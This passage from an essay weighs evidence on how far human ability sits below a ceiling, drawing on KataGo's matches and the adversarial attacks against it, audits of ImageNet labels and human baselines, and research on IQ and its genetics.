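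AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself, whereas the original AlphaGo had started by studying human games. Given a position, its neural network picks out promising moves and estimates who will win. A search then tries out many continuations, which usually leads to a better move than the network's first choice. After each game, training adjusts the network to match the search's moves and the game's result more closely. The improved network makes the search better, and the cycle repeats.

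A program that only imitates human games is unlikely to choose a move that people think is bad. Self-play reinforces such a move if it leads to a win. The original AlphaGo studied human games first and then trained through self-play. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites its 37th move in the second game against Lee, which went against centuries of conventional wisdom and opened new strategies for human players. The network, the search and the positions that come up in its games still limit self-play.

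KataGo, a free program that David Wu published in 2019, also learns from self-play and has become a standard training partner for professionals. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), it beat ELF OpenGo after the equivalent of 513 days of training on one graphics chip. ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. By 2022 KataGo had trained for the equivalent of over 15,000 days on one such chip.

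### Two stones against the best human

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap. He chose two stones because he thought an even game was hopeless and three stones would give him the advantage (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). Some analysts thought a top player might need six (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). Shin had never beaten a similarly strong program in practice, even with two stones (International Business Times, *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*).

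Shin started each game about 18.5 points ahead, and a program estimated his chance of winning at 99%. In the first game, KataGo's second move was so unusual that it made a month of preparation useless. Shin thought the move had probably lost KataGo a point. He resigned when he was nearly 29 points behind, so KataGo had gained about 47 points on him. In the second game, he played a memorised sequence of more than 50 moves that settled a quarter of the board and left less room for surprises. He won by 4.5 points, having given up 14 points of his lead. In the third, he gave up only 7 and won by 11.5.

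The time limits favoured Shin. He had five hours per game plus 30 seconds a move after that, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese report on the match. After winning, Shin said he still couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. Three games are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that the best human is roughly two stones weaker than KataGo under these conditions.

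If top professionals are three or four stones below God, perfect play is only one or two stones above KataGo. But the old guesses were about the professionals of the time, who were probably weaker than Shin. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commented on the match, said that even a three-stone handicap would have been difficult if people hadn't spent ten years learning from AI. If he is right, the old professionals were at least three stones below KataGo, and the lower guess would mean that KataGo already plays perfectly. It doesn't, because it plays better still with more time. So either three stones was too low or part of KataGo's lead comes from exploiting human weaknesses, as the amateur's joke about the Devil suggests.

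### Professionals improved too

Park's view fits a 2023 study in the journal PNAS by Minkyu Shin and colleagues. They used a superhuman program to judge millions of moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, comparing each move's chance of winning with that of the program's own choice. Human decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried before in the same position, and these moves were more often good.

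Professional Go was already highly competitive before 2016, with players who had trained since childhood. They still improved over the next few years, with the same brains, because they could now consult a much stronger program about any position. Before that they had mostly learned from one another, so a mistake that everyone made could go unnoticed for generations. The old level therefore reflected what people knew about Go more than the limit of what they could learn.

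One weakness of this evidence is that a program judged the moves. Players who memorise a program's usual openings will score well even if they play no better once the memorised moves run out. A superhuman program's moves are usually better than a professional's, so some of the improvement is surely real, but how much comes from better thinking is unclear. The study also doesn't show that people can still improve a lot. After ten years of training with programs, the best human still needed a two-stone handicap against them.

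In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly different parts of the board depended on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. They repeatedly added a stone at a random point and had KataGo predict how it would change who ended up owning each area. If one stone affects several distant groups at once, the players have left a lot unresolved. By this measure, human play stayed about the same until 2007, began to change after 2008, and changed most in 2016–2019.

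So the change started before AlphaGo, around the time earlier Go programs were getting stronger. The measure doesn't track skill, so it can't show when players improved. Random moves leave the most unresolved, and stronger amateurs leave less unresolved than weaker ones. But professionals' games now resemble those of programs, which Cerioli and colleagues take as a sign that people have learned to handle more complicated positions. They also found that human error rates keep rising late into the middle of the game, as fights accumulate, while programs' error rates stay low.

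### How weak players beat KataGo

KataGo makes serious mistakes more often than its results against professionals might suggest. Wang and colleagues showed this by training a second program solely to beat it. This attacker played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

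The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits a move, which is enough search to make KataGo much stronger than any human. (A visit is one step of the search, roughly one position examined.) At ten million visits a move, which would take over an hour on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker is a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it.

The attacker wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo often estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until one move before it loses the whole group. A Go expert among the researchers learned the method from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of the time against a top-ranked KataGo on a public server. He won even after giving KataGo a nine-stone handicap, which put it over 100 points ahead at the start. A human professional with that handicap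 would beat practically anyone.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of fixing the problem. KataGo's developer had already added examples of the trick to its training. The researchers also put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds in which it learned to resist an attacker and the attacker then learned to beat it again. Finally, they trained a new program with a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's type was to blame. Each defended program then faced an attacker trained against it, and searched 65,536 visits a move:

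| Defence | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|
| Examples of the trick added to training | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| A different kind of network | 78% |

The first two defences helped against attacks that the programs had already seen, but a slightly different ring was often enough to beat them again. Human players found all the versions about equally easy to defend against. The defences also meant that new attacks required more computation. One new attacker won 81% of its games against the program from the nine rounds at 512 visits, but 4% at 4,096 visits.

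The researchers also found an attack that doesn't involve a ring. KataGo gives away two stones and needs to capture one back, but the rules forbid the capture because it would recreate an earlier position. This attacker won 91% of its games against a December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 visits, though it did worse when KataGo searched more.

The different network also lost, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is either self-play or neural networks in general. Self-play is a plausible cause because a program that plays only against copies of itself gets little practice in positions that neither copy would normally aim for. It can become extremely good at the positions that come up and remain worse than an amateur at others. Learning without human examples removes one limit on a program's play, but it doesn't supply this missing practice.

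These games also contradict the assumption that rating differences add up. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker, but the attacker beats KataGo, so a single rating scale can't describe all four. KataGo is still far better than people at ordinary Go, and the reports of Shin's wins describe normal play. But perfect play has to work against every opponent, and by that standard KataGo is far from perfect.

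For his 2017 estimate of the ceiling in chess, Regan assumed that a top engine would score at least 10% against any opponent. That assumption would have been wrong for KataGo, which scored less than 3% against the attacker. Adding a little randomness, as Regan proposed, would probably not have helped, because the ring is a general plan that people can carry out in many positions. Nobody has shown that chess engines have a similar weakness, but KataGo's was also unknown until someone trained a program to look for it.

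## What image recognition scores show about a ceiling

Image recognition usually appears with chess and Go in lists of tasks at which machines have surpassed people, as in Carlsmith's argument. The claim about image recognition goes back to a 2015 result on one test, ImageNet. In a board game the rules determine who won, but on ImageNet the correct answers are labels that people chose. Their mistakes and arbitrary choices limit how high a system can score by recognizing images correctly.

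### The test and its two scores

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million internet photographs that paid workers sorted into more than 20,000 categories. An annual contest that began in 2010 used 1,000 categories, later including 120 breeds of dog. Each team trained a classifier, a program that assigns images to categories, on about 1.2 million labelled images. The classifier then had to label new images, 100,000 of them in most years.

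Every image has one official label, even if it shows several things. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a picture labelled "strawberry" that also contains an apple. A classifier cannot determine from the picture which fruit the label refers to. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses per image and accepted the answer if any matched the label. Top-5 error is the percentage of images on which all five guesses fail. Top-1 error counts only the first guess and can be much higher. The best single network in Microsoft's *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) had a top-1 error of 21.6% and a top-5 error of 5.7%.

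### Where the human score came from

The usual figure for human performance, a top-5 error of 5.1%, is the score of one person, Andrej Karpathy, who was then at Stanford and shared an office with the contest's organisers. Google's GoogLeNet won the 2014 contest with an error of 6.7%. Karpathy (2014) explains in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* that he wanted to put this result in perspective by measuring how well a person would do.

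He used a web page that showed each image next to the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 example photographs for each category. After practising on 500 images, he labelled 1,500 from the test. The work went at about one image a minute, though a difficult dog or monkey could take several. GoogLeNet's error on the same 1,500 images was 6.8%, so Karpathy won. (His website says that people jokingly call him the "reference human for ImageNet".)

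A second person practised on only 100 images, then labelled 258 with an error rate of 12.0%. In nearly half of those errors, the person had not thought of the right category. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports a median error rate of 19% for five people who tried the same web page without training.

Karpathy's score wasn't the human limit either. He and the second person both labelled the same 204 images, and at least one of them was right on all but 2.4%. That figure understates human error, since it allows ten guesses per image instead of five, but it shows that the two often failed on different images.

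Most of Karpathy's errors had little to do with eyesight. He never missed an object because it was small or thin, which caused about a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors. Russakovsky and colleagues attribute 37% of Karpathy's errors to closely related categories, such as breeds of dog, and 24% to his not knowing that a category was on the list. Someone who knew the categories better might have beaten him easily.

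Microsoft published the first machine result below 5.1% in February 2015, when six networks working together had an error of 4.94% on the full test. The difference of 0.16 points is about two images in 1,500, and the margin of error on Karpathy's score is roughly a point either way, so the result was a statistical tie with one well-practised person. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, which reported the result, cautions that it doesn't show machine vision to be better than human vision in general, and the system still failed on 49% of letter openers.

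Some histories, including the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), say a later Microsoft network, ResNet, was the first to pass the human score. It won that year with an error of 3.57%, a much clearer lead over the human score. The organisers retired this part of the contest after 2017, when the winning error was 2.25%.

### Mistakes in the official answers

To collect pictures of Border terriers, the organisers searched the web for "Border terrier" and asked workers whether each result showed one. Workers did not have to choose between the 1,000 categories. A worker asked only whether a picture shows a quill may accept a picture of a feather boa, although "feather boa" is also a category and fits it better.

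The organisers checked 1,500 test labels and found five errors, or 0.3%. In 2021 Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller examined the 50,000 validation images, a separate set with public labels. They used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels, paid workers to check them, and estimated that about 6% of the validation labels were wrong. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a survey of machine results, gives the same figure.

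The newest audit, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), puts the figure at about 12%. Seven trained annotators reviewed the whole validation set with suggestions from AI models. They found that 3.8% of the images show nothing from the 1,000 categories and that a third have more than one correct label. Differing standards probably explain part of the gap between 0.3% and 12%, since a label can look acceptable until someone compares it with the alternatives.

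Suppose that 6% of the labels are wrong and a classifier gets one guess per image. A perfect classifier disagrees with all the wrong labels, so it scores 94%. A classifier that scores 96% must agree with at least two of the six wrong labels in every hundred. Classifiers can learn to reproduce wrong labels because their training labels came from the same process and contain the same kinds of mistakes. Above 94%, a higher score therefore means better imitation of the labellers rather than better recognition.

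Something similar happens with real classifiers. EVA-02, the most accurate one that Volkov and colleagues tested, agreed with the original label on 91.3% of the images that show a valid category. Their results imply that images with valid original labels can account for at most 88.5 of those percentage points. The other 2.8 points, nearly 1,400 images, must come from agreeing with labels that the new annotators rejected, so EVA-02 reproduced at least a third of the rejected labels. The annotators were not experts on wildlife, so EVA-02 may have been right in a few of these cases.

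This limit matters less when a classifier gets five guesses, because it can list both the true answer and the label that a careless worker would have accepted. That helps to explain how top-5 error fell to 2.25% on a test with so many doubtful labels.

### Scores with better answers

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, graded ImageNet's original labels as if a classifier had produced them. They used a range of classifiers to collect possible labels for every validation image, and kept the original label where all the classifiers agreed with it. Human raters reviewed the remaining 24,889 images, with five raters on each task, and could accept several labels for one image. The original labels matched the new ones on 90.0% of images, slightly less often than the two best individual classifiers, which matched on about 90.5%.

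As classifiers became more accurate, gains on the old labels also came with smaller gains on the new ones. Among the less accurate half of the classifiers, each extra point on the old labels went with 0.86 points on the new ones, compared with only 0.51 among the more accurate half. The best classifiers were still improving, but part of their apparent improvement came from learning the labellers' habits.

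Relabelling also raised people's scores. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues spent a year on a much larger version of Karpathy's experiment. Trained labellers first listed every acceptable label for 40,000 images, and then five of the labellers took the test. Only the latest classifiers, from 2020, matched the best of the five. On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, people were still 4% more accurate than the best classifier.

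Some of the test images came from ImageNetV2, a newer set that four of the same researchers had collected by repeating the original procedure. The people did equally well on both sets, while every classifier did worse on the new one. Five years after the headlines about superhuman vision, people were still better at recognising ordinary objects, and their lead grew to about 10% on the new images. A comparison on the original images alone would not have shown the larger gap, and Shankar and colleagues warn that direct comparisons may overstate how well machines do.

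Vasudevan and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed the mistakes that remained. The best classifiers were by then over 97% accurate on images for which earlier reviewers had listed all the labels they considered acceptable. Nearly half of the classifiers' supposed mistakes were valid answers that those reviewers had missed, so the true error rate was probably under 2%. But 40% of the real mistakes were obviously wrong to human reviewers, so the classifiers still misclassified some clear pictures.

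### The lowest error any classifier could reach

Correcting mistakes can't remove all the error, because some pictures don't contain enough information to determine the label. ImageNet has separate categories called "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and the pictures in them look the same. If each label is equally likely, even the best possible classifier will be wrong half the time on these pictures.

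The lowest error that any classifier could reach is called the Bayes error. It is the irreducible error of a classification task, much as chance and missing information limit a forecaster. If p(y | x) is the probability that picture x has label y, the best single guess is the most probable label, and

Bayes error = 1 − average of the highest p(y | x) for each picture

For example, suppose 80% of pictures have only one possible label and the other 20% have two equally likely labels. The best possible classifier gets all of the first group right and half of the second, so the Bayes error is 1 − (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 10%. With two guesses per picture, the error would be zero.

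In practice nobody knows these probabilities. Beyer and colleagues estimated the best possible score by assuming that the official label was chosen at random from the acceptable ones. A picture with one acceptable label then counts as 1, a picture with two as ½ and a picture with four as ¼, and the average for a category is the highest accuracy a classifier could be expected to reach. Most pictures of desktop computers also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so the estimated maximum for that category was only 29.9%.

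Two of the classifiers scored 71.1% on desktop computers, although the method had estimated a Bayes error of about 70% for that class. They beat the supposed limit because the official labels were not random choices. A picture found by searching for "desktop computer" may differ in composition from one found by searching for "monitor", and a classifier can learn the difference. These scores mean that the real Bayes error is no more than about 29%, give or take some luck with the sample, but how much lower it is remains unknown.

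The limit also depends on what information the classifier has besides the image. One photograph of a snake had the official label "Saharan horned viper", but Volkov and colleagues traced it to a wildlife biologist in Utah and changed the label to "sidewinder". The two species look almost identical to non-experts. A person or machine given the photograph's origin could have chosen the right label without examining the snake more closely.

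### Why small gains can be large

Halving the error from 2% to 1% only raises accuracy from 98% to 99%. That looks trivial next to the progress between 2010 and 2012, when the winning classifier's accuracy rose by almost 12 points. But the earlier gain removed only 42% of the errors. The choice of scale changes the whole history of the contest:

| Year | Winning top-5 error | Accuracy | Times the error had halved since 2010 |
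|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | 71.8% | 0 |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 74.2% | 0.1 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 83.6% | 0.8 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 93.3% | 2.1 |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 96.4% | 3.0 |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 97.8% | 3.6 |

A blogger who surveyed AI progress in 2017 concluded from accuracy scores that image recognition was slowing down as machines reached the human level. The blogger later withdrew the claim because gains in accuracy have to shrink near 100%, as they do on Humanity's Last Exam. On a logarithmic scale, where each halving of the error counts equally, progress from 2010 to 2016 was roughly steady apart from a jump in 2012. That jump came from AlexNet, the entry that made neural networks the standard method.

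Counting halvings can mislead in the opposite direction, because it treats zero error as the goal even if the Bayes error is higher. If no classifier could get below a top-5 error of 2%, the 2015 winner would have had 1.57 percentage points of avoidable error and the 2017 winner 0.25, a drop of 84% in two years. The last column of the table shows the same improvement as less than one halving. Researchers would need to know the Bayes error to tell whether progress is slowing because ability has stalled or because little avoidable error is left.

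### Image tests in 2026

By late 2026, general-purpose AI models could both sort pictures into categories and answer questions about them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, some in text and some about images. For example, models had to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that had no steam rising from them, and name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants, developed from questions that at least one model in a trial panel had got wrong at least once in four tries.

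The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a group, they averaged 86%. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Some drop is inevitable under this rule. A model that is right 97% of the time, with random errors, will give four correct answers in a row only 89% of the time.

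Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. The best models were still unreliable at some things most people can do by looking. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models had failed, so the results don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

Other tests found larger gaps. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 85 questions that require searching around an image, for example to count its separate regions. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5, the best of six models in July, got 10.6%. OpenAI has since released much stronger models. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a November test of basic perception, gave eight models three attempts at each question. No model answered correctly in any attempt on 16% of all the questions and 62% of the counting questions. These figures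 exclude GPT-6 Astra, which the test's makers added later and which came first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities tested.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models and attributed 53% to perception and 5% to abstract reasoning. When five or more models failed the same task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. This suggests a shared weakness in how developers build or train the models, which they may be able to fix, rather than a limit on what a machine could see.

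### Why this is weak evidence of headroom

On the contest's own measure, Karpathy was right on 94.9% of images, so no classifier could beat him by more than 5.1 points. The machines' lead looks bigger when measured by errors, because the 2017 winner made fewer than half as many as he did. But most of his errors came from not knowing dog breeds or not remembering the list of categories. The lead is therefore poor evidence that a machine can see better than a person, though it is good evidence that a machine can memorise 1,000 categories better than someone who has practised for a day or two.

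A larger problem is that people decide which ImageNet answers count as correct. If a classifier correctly identifies something that every labeller missed, its answer is marked wrong. ImageNet scores could therefore show machines catching up with careful human judgement, but not how far they might go beyond it. Chess and Go are much better evidence of how much room there is above human ability, because a program can win with a move no human would consider.

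These scores don't show that human vision is near its ceiling. A better test would use questions whose answers can be checked without relying on anyone's eyesight, such as distances that can be measured with a tape. *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial judgement, comes closer. On questions such as how many objects are near another one, people were right 71.3% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 85.6%. The researchers rechecked every question that both human participants had missed and found the official answer correct each time, so errors in the official answers don't explain the gap.

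The 14-point gap in judging distances is some evidence that scores can rise above those of ordinary people, though the people and the models answered different sets of questions. It is less clear how far scores can rise above those of the best people. On ImageNet, untrained volunteers had a median error of 19%, while Karpathy, after practice, had 5.1%. Practice might also close much of the gap in judging distances.

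## What differences in human IQ show about a ceiling

Karpathy's lead over untrained volunteers came mostly from practice, but people with similar schooling also differ widely in ability. Carlsmith sees these differences as one reason to think humans are far below any limit, since brains with the same general design can evidently perform very differently. Most attempts to quantify this argument use IQ, and some of the resulting figures are meaningless.

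### Why the top score is about 195

Because IQ scores are ranks fitted to a bell curve, the curve fixes how many people can have each score:

| IQ | People at or above it | Number in a world of 8.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 1 in 44 | 190 million |
| 145 | 1 in 740 | 11 million |
| 160 | 1 in 31,600 | 260,000 |
| 175 | 1 in 3.5 million | 2,350 |
| 190 | 1 in 1 billion | 8 |
| 195 | 1 in 8 billion | 1 |
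| 300 | 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 0 |

The most able person alive therefore has an IQ of about 195, regardless of what they can do. If the population doubled, the top score would rise to about 197, even if the newcomers were no more able than everyone else. If only 1,000 people were alive, it would be about 146. So 195 isn't a ceiling on ability, and "IQ 300" doesn't refer to a known level of ability above it.

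IQ ranks people against each other, so no machine could be given an IQ of 300, because there is nobody to rank it against at that level. A machine that beat everyone at every test could only be placed above 195, the score for the best person, whether it was slightly better than that person or a million times better. This undermines a common argument about machines, which notes that people with an IQ of 100 hold ordinary jobs and people with an IQ of 150 do original physics, and then asks what a machine with an IQ of 300 could do.

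(Some famous scores above 200 come from an older method, which divided a child's "mental age" by their real age. A six-year-old who did as well as the average nine-year-old got 150. The method doesn't work for adults, whose results stop rising with age.)

Ranks also hide changes in ability. The Finnish army grades conscripts' test results from 1 to 9, with 5 meant to be the average. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) describes how raw results rose slowly for years until the average grade reached 5.87. The army then apparently reset the scale, and the next year's average grade fell to 5.17 even though raw results had risen again.

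Over the past century, raw scores on some IQ tests rose by the equivalent of 30 points, while average IQ stayed at 100. The physicist Stephen Hsu attributes this rise largely to better schooling and living conditions in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014). If he is right, the average person in 1900 was well below what their genes would have allowed in a better environment. We can infer little from this about the most able people of the time, who often already had an unusually good education.

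Very high scores are also unreliable. Erik Hoel writes in *Your IQ isn't 160. No one's is* (The Intrinsic Perspective) that the typical error of an IQ test is about seven points, and that errors are commonly two to four times larger for very high scores. Even if the correlation between two sittings is 0.9, someone who scores 160 on the first should expect about 154 on the second, because part of the first score was luck.

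Hoel is equally sceptical about the IQs of great scientists. Hsu cites a 1952 study by the psychologist Anne Roe, who reported that 64 eminent scientists had median scores about four standard deviations above average. But Roe built her own test from college-entrance questions and had no data on how the general public would score. She converted the scientists' results into IQs using a group of doctoral students who had taken both her test and others. Her figures are too unreliable to show that such scientists need an IQ of 160.

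### Whether more ability still helps at the top

If the most able people were close to a ceiling, the differences between them should hardly affect what they achieve. Some psychologists have proposed such a plateau, often at an IQ of about 120. Seventy-nine academics wrote in the journal *Science* in 2005 that there was little evidence that people with the very highest test scores had more successful scientific careers.

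Ordinary tests can't settle this because many able people get nearly full marks. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley founded in 1971, avoided the problem by giving 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, a college-entrance exam meant for people about four years older. Children who would all have come top of their class got very different scores. *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) reviews what became of them.

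About 1% of Americans have a doctorate. By age 33, about 25% of the group chosen from the top 1 in 100 had one, including degrees in law and medicine, as did over 30% of those from the top 1 in 200 and over 50% of those from the top 1 in 10,000.

The researchers had recruited these groups in different years, so Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005), in *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths*, also compared people within groups. Among 1,975 people in the top 1%, they compared the quarter with the highest mathematics scores, who averaged 620 at about age 12, to the lowest quarter, who averaged 455. Twenty years later, the top quarter had more doctorates, higher incomes and more tenured posts at leading universities, and 13.2% of them held a patent, compared with 4.8% of the bottom quarter. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) found that patents and publications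 rose with early scores even among people with the same level of degree.

These are large differences for one test taken at age 12, but nearly seven-eighths of the top quarter had no patent, so other things clearly matter too. Lubinski and Benbow compared the 1-in-10,000 group with students from America's best graduate programmes in science and engineering, who had not been selected for their childhood scores. The two groups had similar careers, but 26.6% of the graduate students held a patent, compared with 19.0% of those who had qualified for the 1-in-10,000 group in mathematics.

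Hoel's main objection, in The Intrinsic Perspective's *IQ discourse is increasingly unhinged*, is that Stanley set out to help the children. He set up fast-paced classes, summer courses and tutoring, and 95% of one group skipped grades or sped up their schooling in some other way. If the highest scorers got the most help, that help may partly explain their later success. *When lightning strikes twice* (Makel, 2016) reports similar careers among 259 equally able children whom Duke University identified, 37% of whom had doctorates by age 40. This doesn't answer Hoel's objection, because Duke's talent programme also existed to help such children.

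The Finnish army's test results are a better check, because they cover about 80% of the men born in Finland between 1962 and 1979 and the army doesn't coach the high scorers. Terviö cites a study that matched these results with patent records. About 7% of men with the top score in visual and spatial reasoning became inventors, compared with less than 1% of men below the median, and the share who became inventors kept rising with the overall score. High scorers may still have had better schools or richer parents, but a special programme for them can't explain the result.

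Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, looked for a plateau across the whole population. They used four long-running studies of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain to compare ability in youth with later education, work, health and social life. For each outcome, they tested whether a curve fit the data better than a straight line. The straight lines explained between 0.2% and 25.6% of the differences between people, depending on the kind of outcome, and curves explained only another 0.1% on average. The researchers found no score beyond which more ability stopped helping or became harmful.

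Hoel concludes from another result in the same study that the benefits of a high IQ fade out. Among the top 10% of scorers, only 20 of 214 outcomes differed significantly between the upper and lower halves, and chance alone would produce about 11. Among the top 20%, 48 outcomes differed.

But a straight line would produce roughly the same result. The two halves of the whole population differ by 24 IQ points on average, while the two halves of the top 10% differ by only about nine. The second comparison also has a tenth as many people. Together, these differences make it about eight times less sensitive, so an effect that was very clear in the full sample could easily go undetected. The comparison therefore can't distinguish a plateau from a steady slope. Hoel's claim that you can learn very little about an individual from a few IQ points at the top is better supported.

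Average cognitive ability levels off among top earners in Swedish data but not in Finnish data. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) found that among 59,000 Swedish men, average ability stopped rising above about €60,000 a year, at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than those just below them. Terviö later made nearly the same comparison with Finnish data and found that average ability rose more steeply near the top, where 29% of the highest-earning 1% had the highest test grade. He doesn't know why the two countries differ.

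Even the Swedish result wouldn't show that extra ability stops raising pay, because it measures how able the highest earners are, not how much the ablest people earn. If many of the highest earners are heirs or lucky founders, their average ability can be modest even though more ability always raises a person's expected pay.

### People beyond anyone yet born

Hsu thinks that no one who has ever lived has come close to the intelligence human genes allow. He estimates that people differ at roughly 10,000 places in the genome that affect intelligence. Each has a tiny effect, and the rarer version usually lowers ability. Unusually able people happened to inherit fewer of the harmful versions. Everyone has inherited some, because the odds against inheriting none are astronomical.

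He then estimates how able such a person would be. If N variants add up independently, one standard deviation of ability corresponds to about √N of them, or 100 when N is 10,000. John von Neumann, whom many physicists of his time considered the quickest mind they had met, might have been six standard deviations above average, with 600 more helpful versions than the average person. Someone with all 10,000 would be about 100 standard deviations above average.

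The 100 is too high even on Hsu's assumptions, because the shortcut ignores how common the harmful versions are. If a share p of people carry the harmful version at each place, the average person has Np of them and the standard deviation is √(Np(1 − p)). Removing them all therefore gains

√(Np/(1 − p)) standard deviations.

This gives 100 standard deviations only if p is one-half. Hsu's own example uses p = 0.1. The average person then carries 1,000 harmful versions, with a standard deviation of 30, so the possible gain is 33 standard deviations.

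Genes also explain only part of the differences in test scores, which shrinks the gain further. If they account for half of the variance, as Hsu thinks they do in good conditions, 33 genetic standard deviations correspond to about 24 on the test. *No, intelligence is not like height* quotes a much lower estimate of 15% for the direct effect of genes, with a wide margin of error, which would leave 13. The count of 10,000 variants is also uncertain, since the noise in Hsu's data was larger than the signal he was trying to measure. Still, 13 standard deviations is twice von Neumann's supposed lead, so the argument holds even with these corrections. It could still fail because it assumes that the effects keep adding up.

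Within the normal range of IQ, the effects of genetic variants seem to add together. Relatives resemble one another roughly in proportion to the genes they share. The correlation in IQ is 0.82 for identical twins who grew up together, 0.47 for ordinary siblings and 0.05 for adopted siblings. Hsu also explains why interactions between variants should matter little. If one person in ten carries each of two rare variants, only one in a hundred carries both, so any interaction between them hardly affects the population.

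That is a good reason to trust the additive model for predicting differences between ordinary people. It is a bad reason to trust it for a genome unlike any that has existed, because the combinations that might matter there are the ones nobody has observed. Suppose x is the number of standard deviations by which someone's genes exceed the average on the additive model, and real ability is

x − x²/20.

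Among ordinary people, the curved part accounts for only about 0.5% of the genetic differences, so researchers would struggle to detect it. Yet on this curve, ability peaks at 5 when x is 10, returns to average at 20, and is far below average at 33. Nobody knows whether intelligence follows such a curve, but it would fit the twin data about as well as a straight line does.

The danger of extrapolating the additive model is easier to see with height, which Hsu estimates is affected by a similar number of variants. Men's heights have a standard deviation of about 7 centimetres, so a man 33 standard deviations above average would be about 4 metres tall. With normal proportions, he would weigh about 12 times as much as an average man, but his leg bones would have only five times the cross-section. The additive model would fail well below that height.

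Hsu replies that plant and animal breeders routinely push traits far beyond their original range. After more than 100 generations of selection, the maize strains with the most and the least oil differ by 32 standard deviations of the original population. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, while farm chickens lay almost one a day, a rate that probably no wild chicken ever reached.

This is evidence that a species can contain far more potential than any of its members show. Even if the high-oil strain accounts for only half of the gap in maize, it moved 16 standard deviations, which would have sounded absurd at the start. But oil content is simpler than problem-solving ability, which depends on many parts of the brain working together. Breeders also feed and protect animals that could not survive in the wild, and they accept that a hen's bones suffer when so much of her calcium goes into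 eggshells.

The chickens also illustrate a practical ceiling. A hen needs about a day to form an egg, so breeders can't produce hens that lay much more than one a day, however many helpful genetic variants remain. Someone could have predicted that limit from knowing how hens make eggs, but not from the additive model. Nobody understands brains well enough to make the equivalent prediction for intelligence.

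### What a better brain might cost

If greater intelligence was so easily available, it is odd that humans didn't evolve it. Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig argue in *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* (2011) that improvements usually have drawbacks. A larger brain needs more energy, and an adult's brain already uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. A baby with a larger head is harder to deliver. Longer connections between brain cells take up space and slow signals down.

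Some of the drawbacks affect thinking itself. Someone who concentrates harder may miss what is happening around them. A person who forgets nothing may struggle to ignore detail and see what several cases have in common. Stimulant drugs tend to help people whose attention is poor and can make others perform worse, which suggests that more of a useful quality is not always better.

The food a larger brain needs and the difficulty of giving birth to a baby with a larger head limit what evolution would favour, but not necessarily what a brain could do. Natural selection would work against a change that doubled someone's ability at mathematics but slightly reduced their number of surviving children. Plentiful food and Caesarean births have since eased these limits, and childbirth does not limit the size of a machine. Trade-offs between different aspects of thinking are more serious because they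 could apply to any mind with fixed resources, although a mind with more resources could improve both.

If human brains had already reached the point where any gain in ability caused harm elsewhere, the most able people should tend to have worse health or social lives. Brown and colleagues found almost no sign of this. But their studies include few people with IQs above 150, so harms could still appear above that level.

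### Faults in a common design

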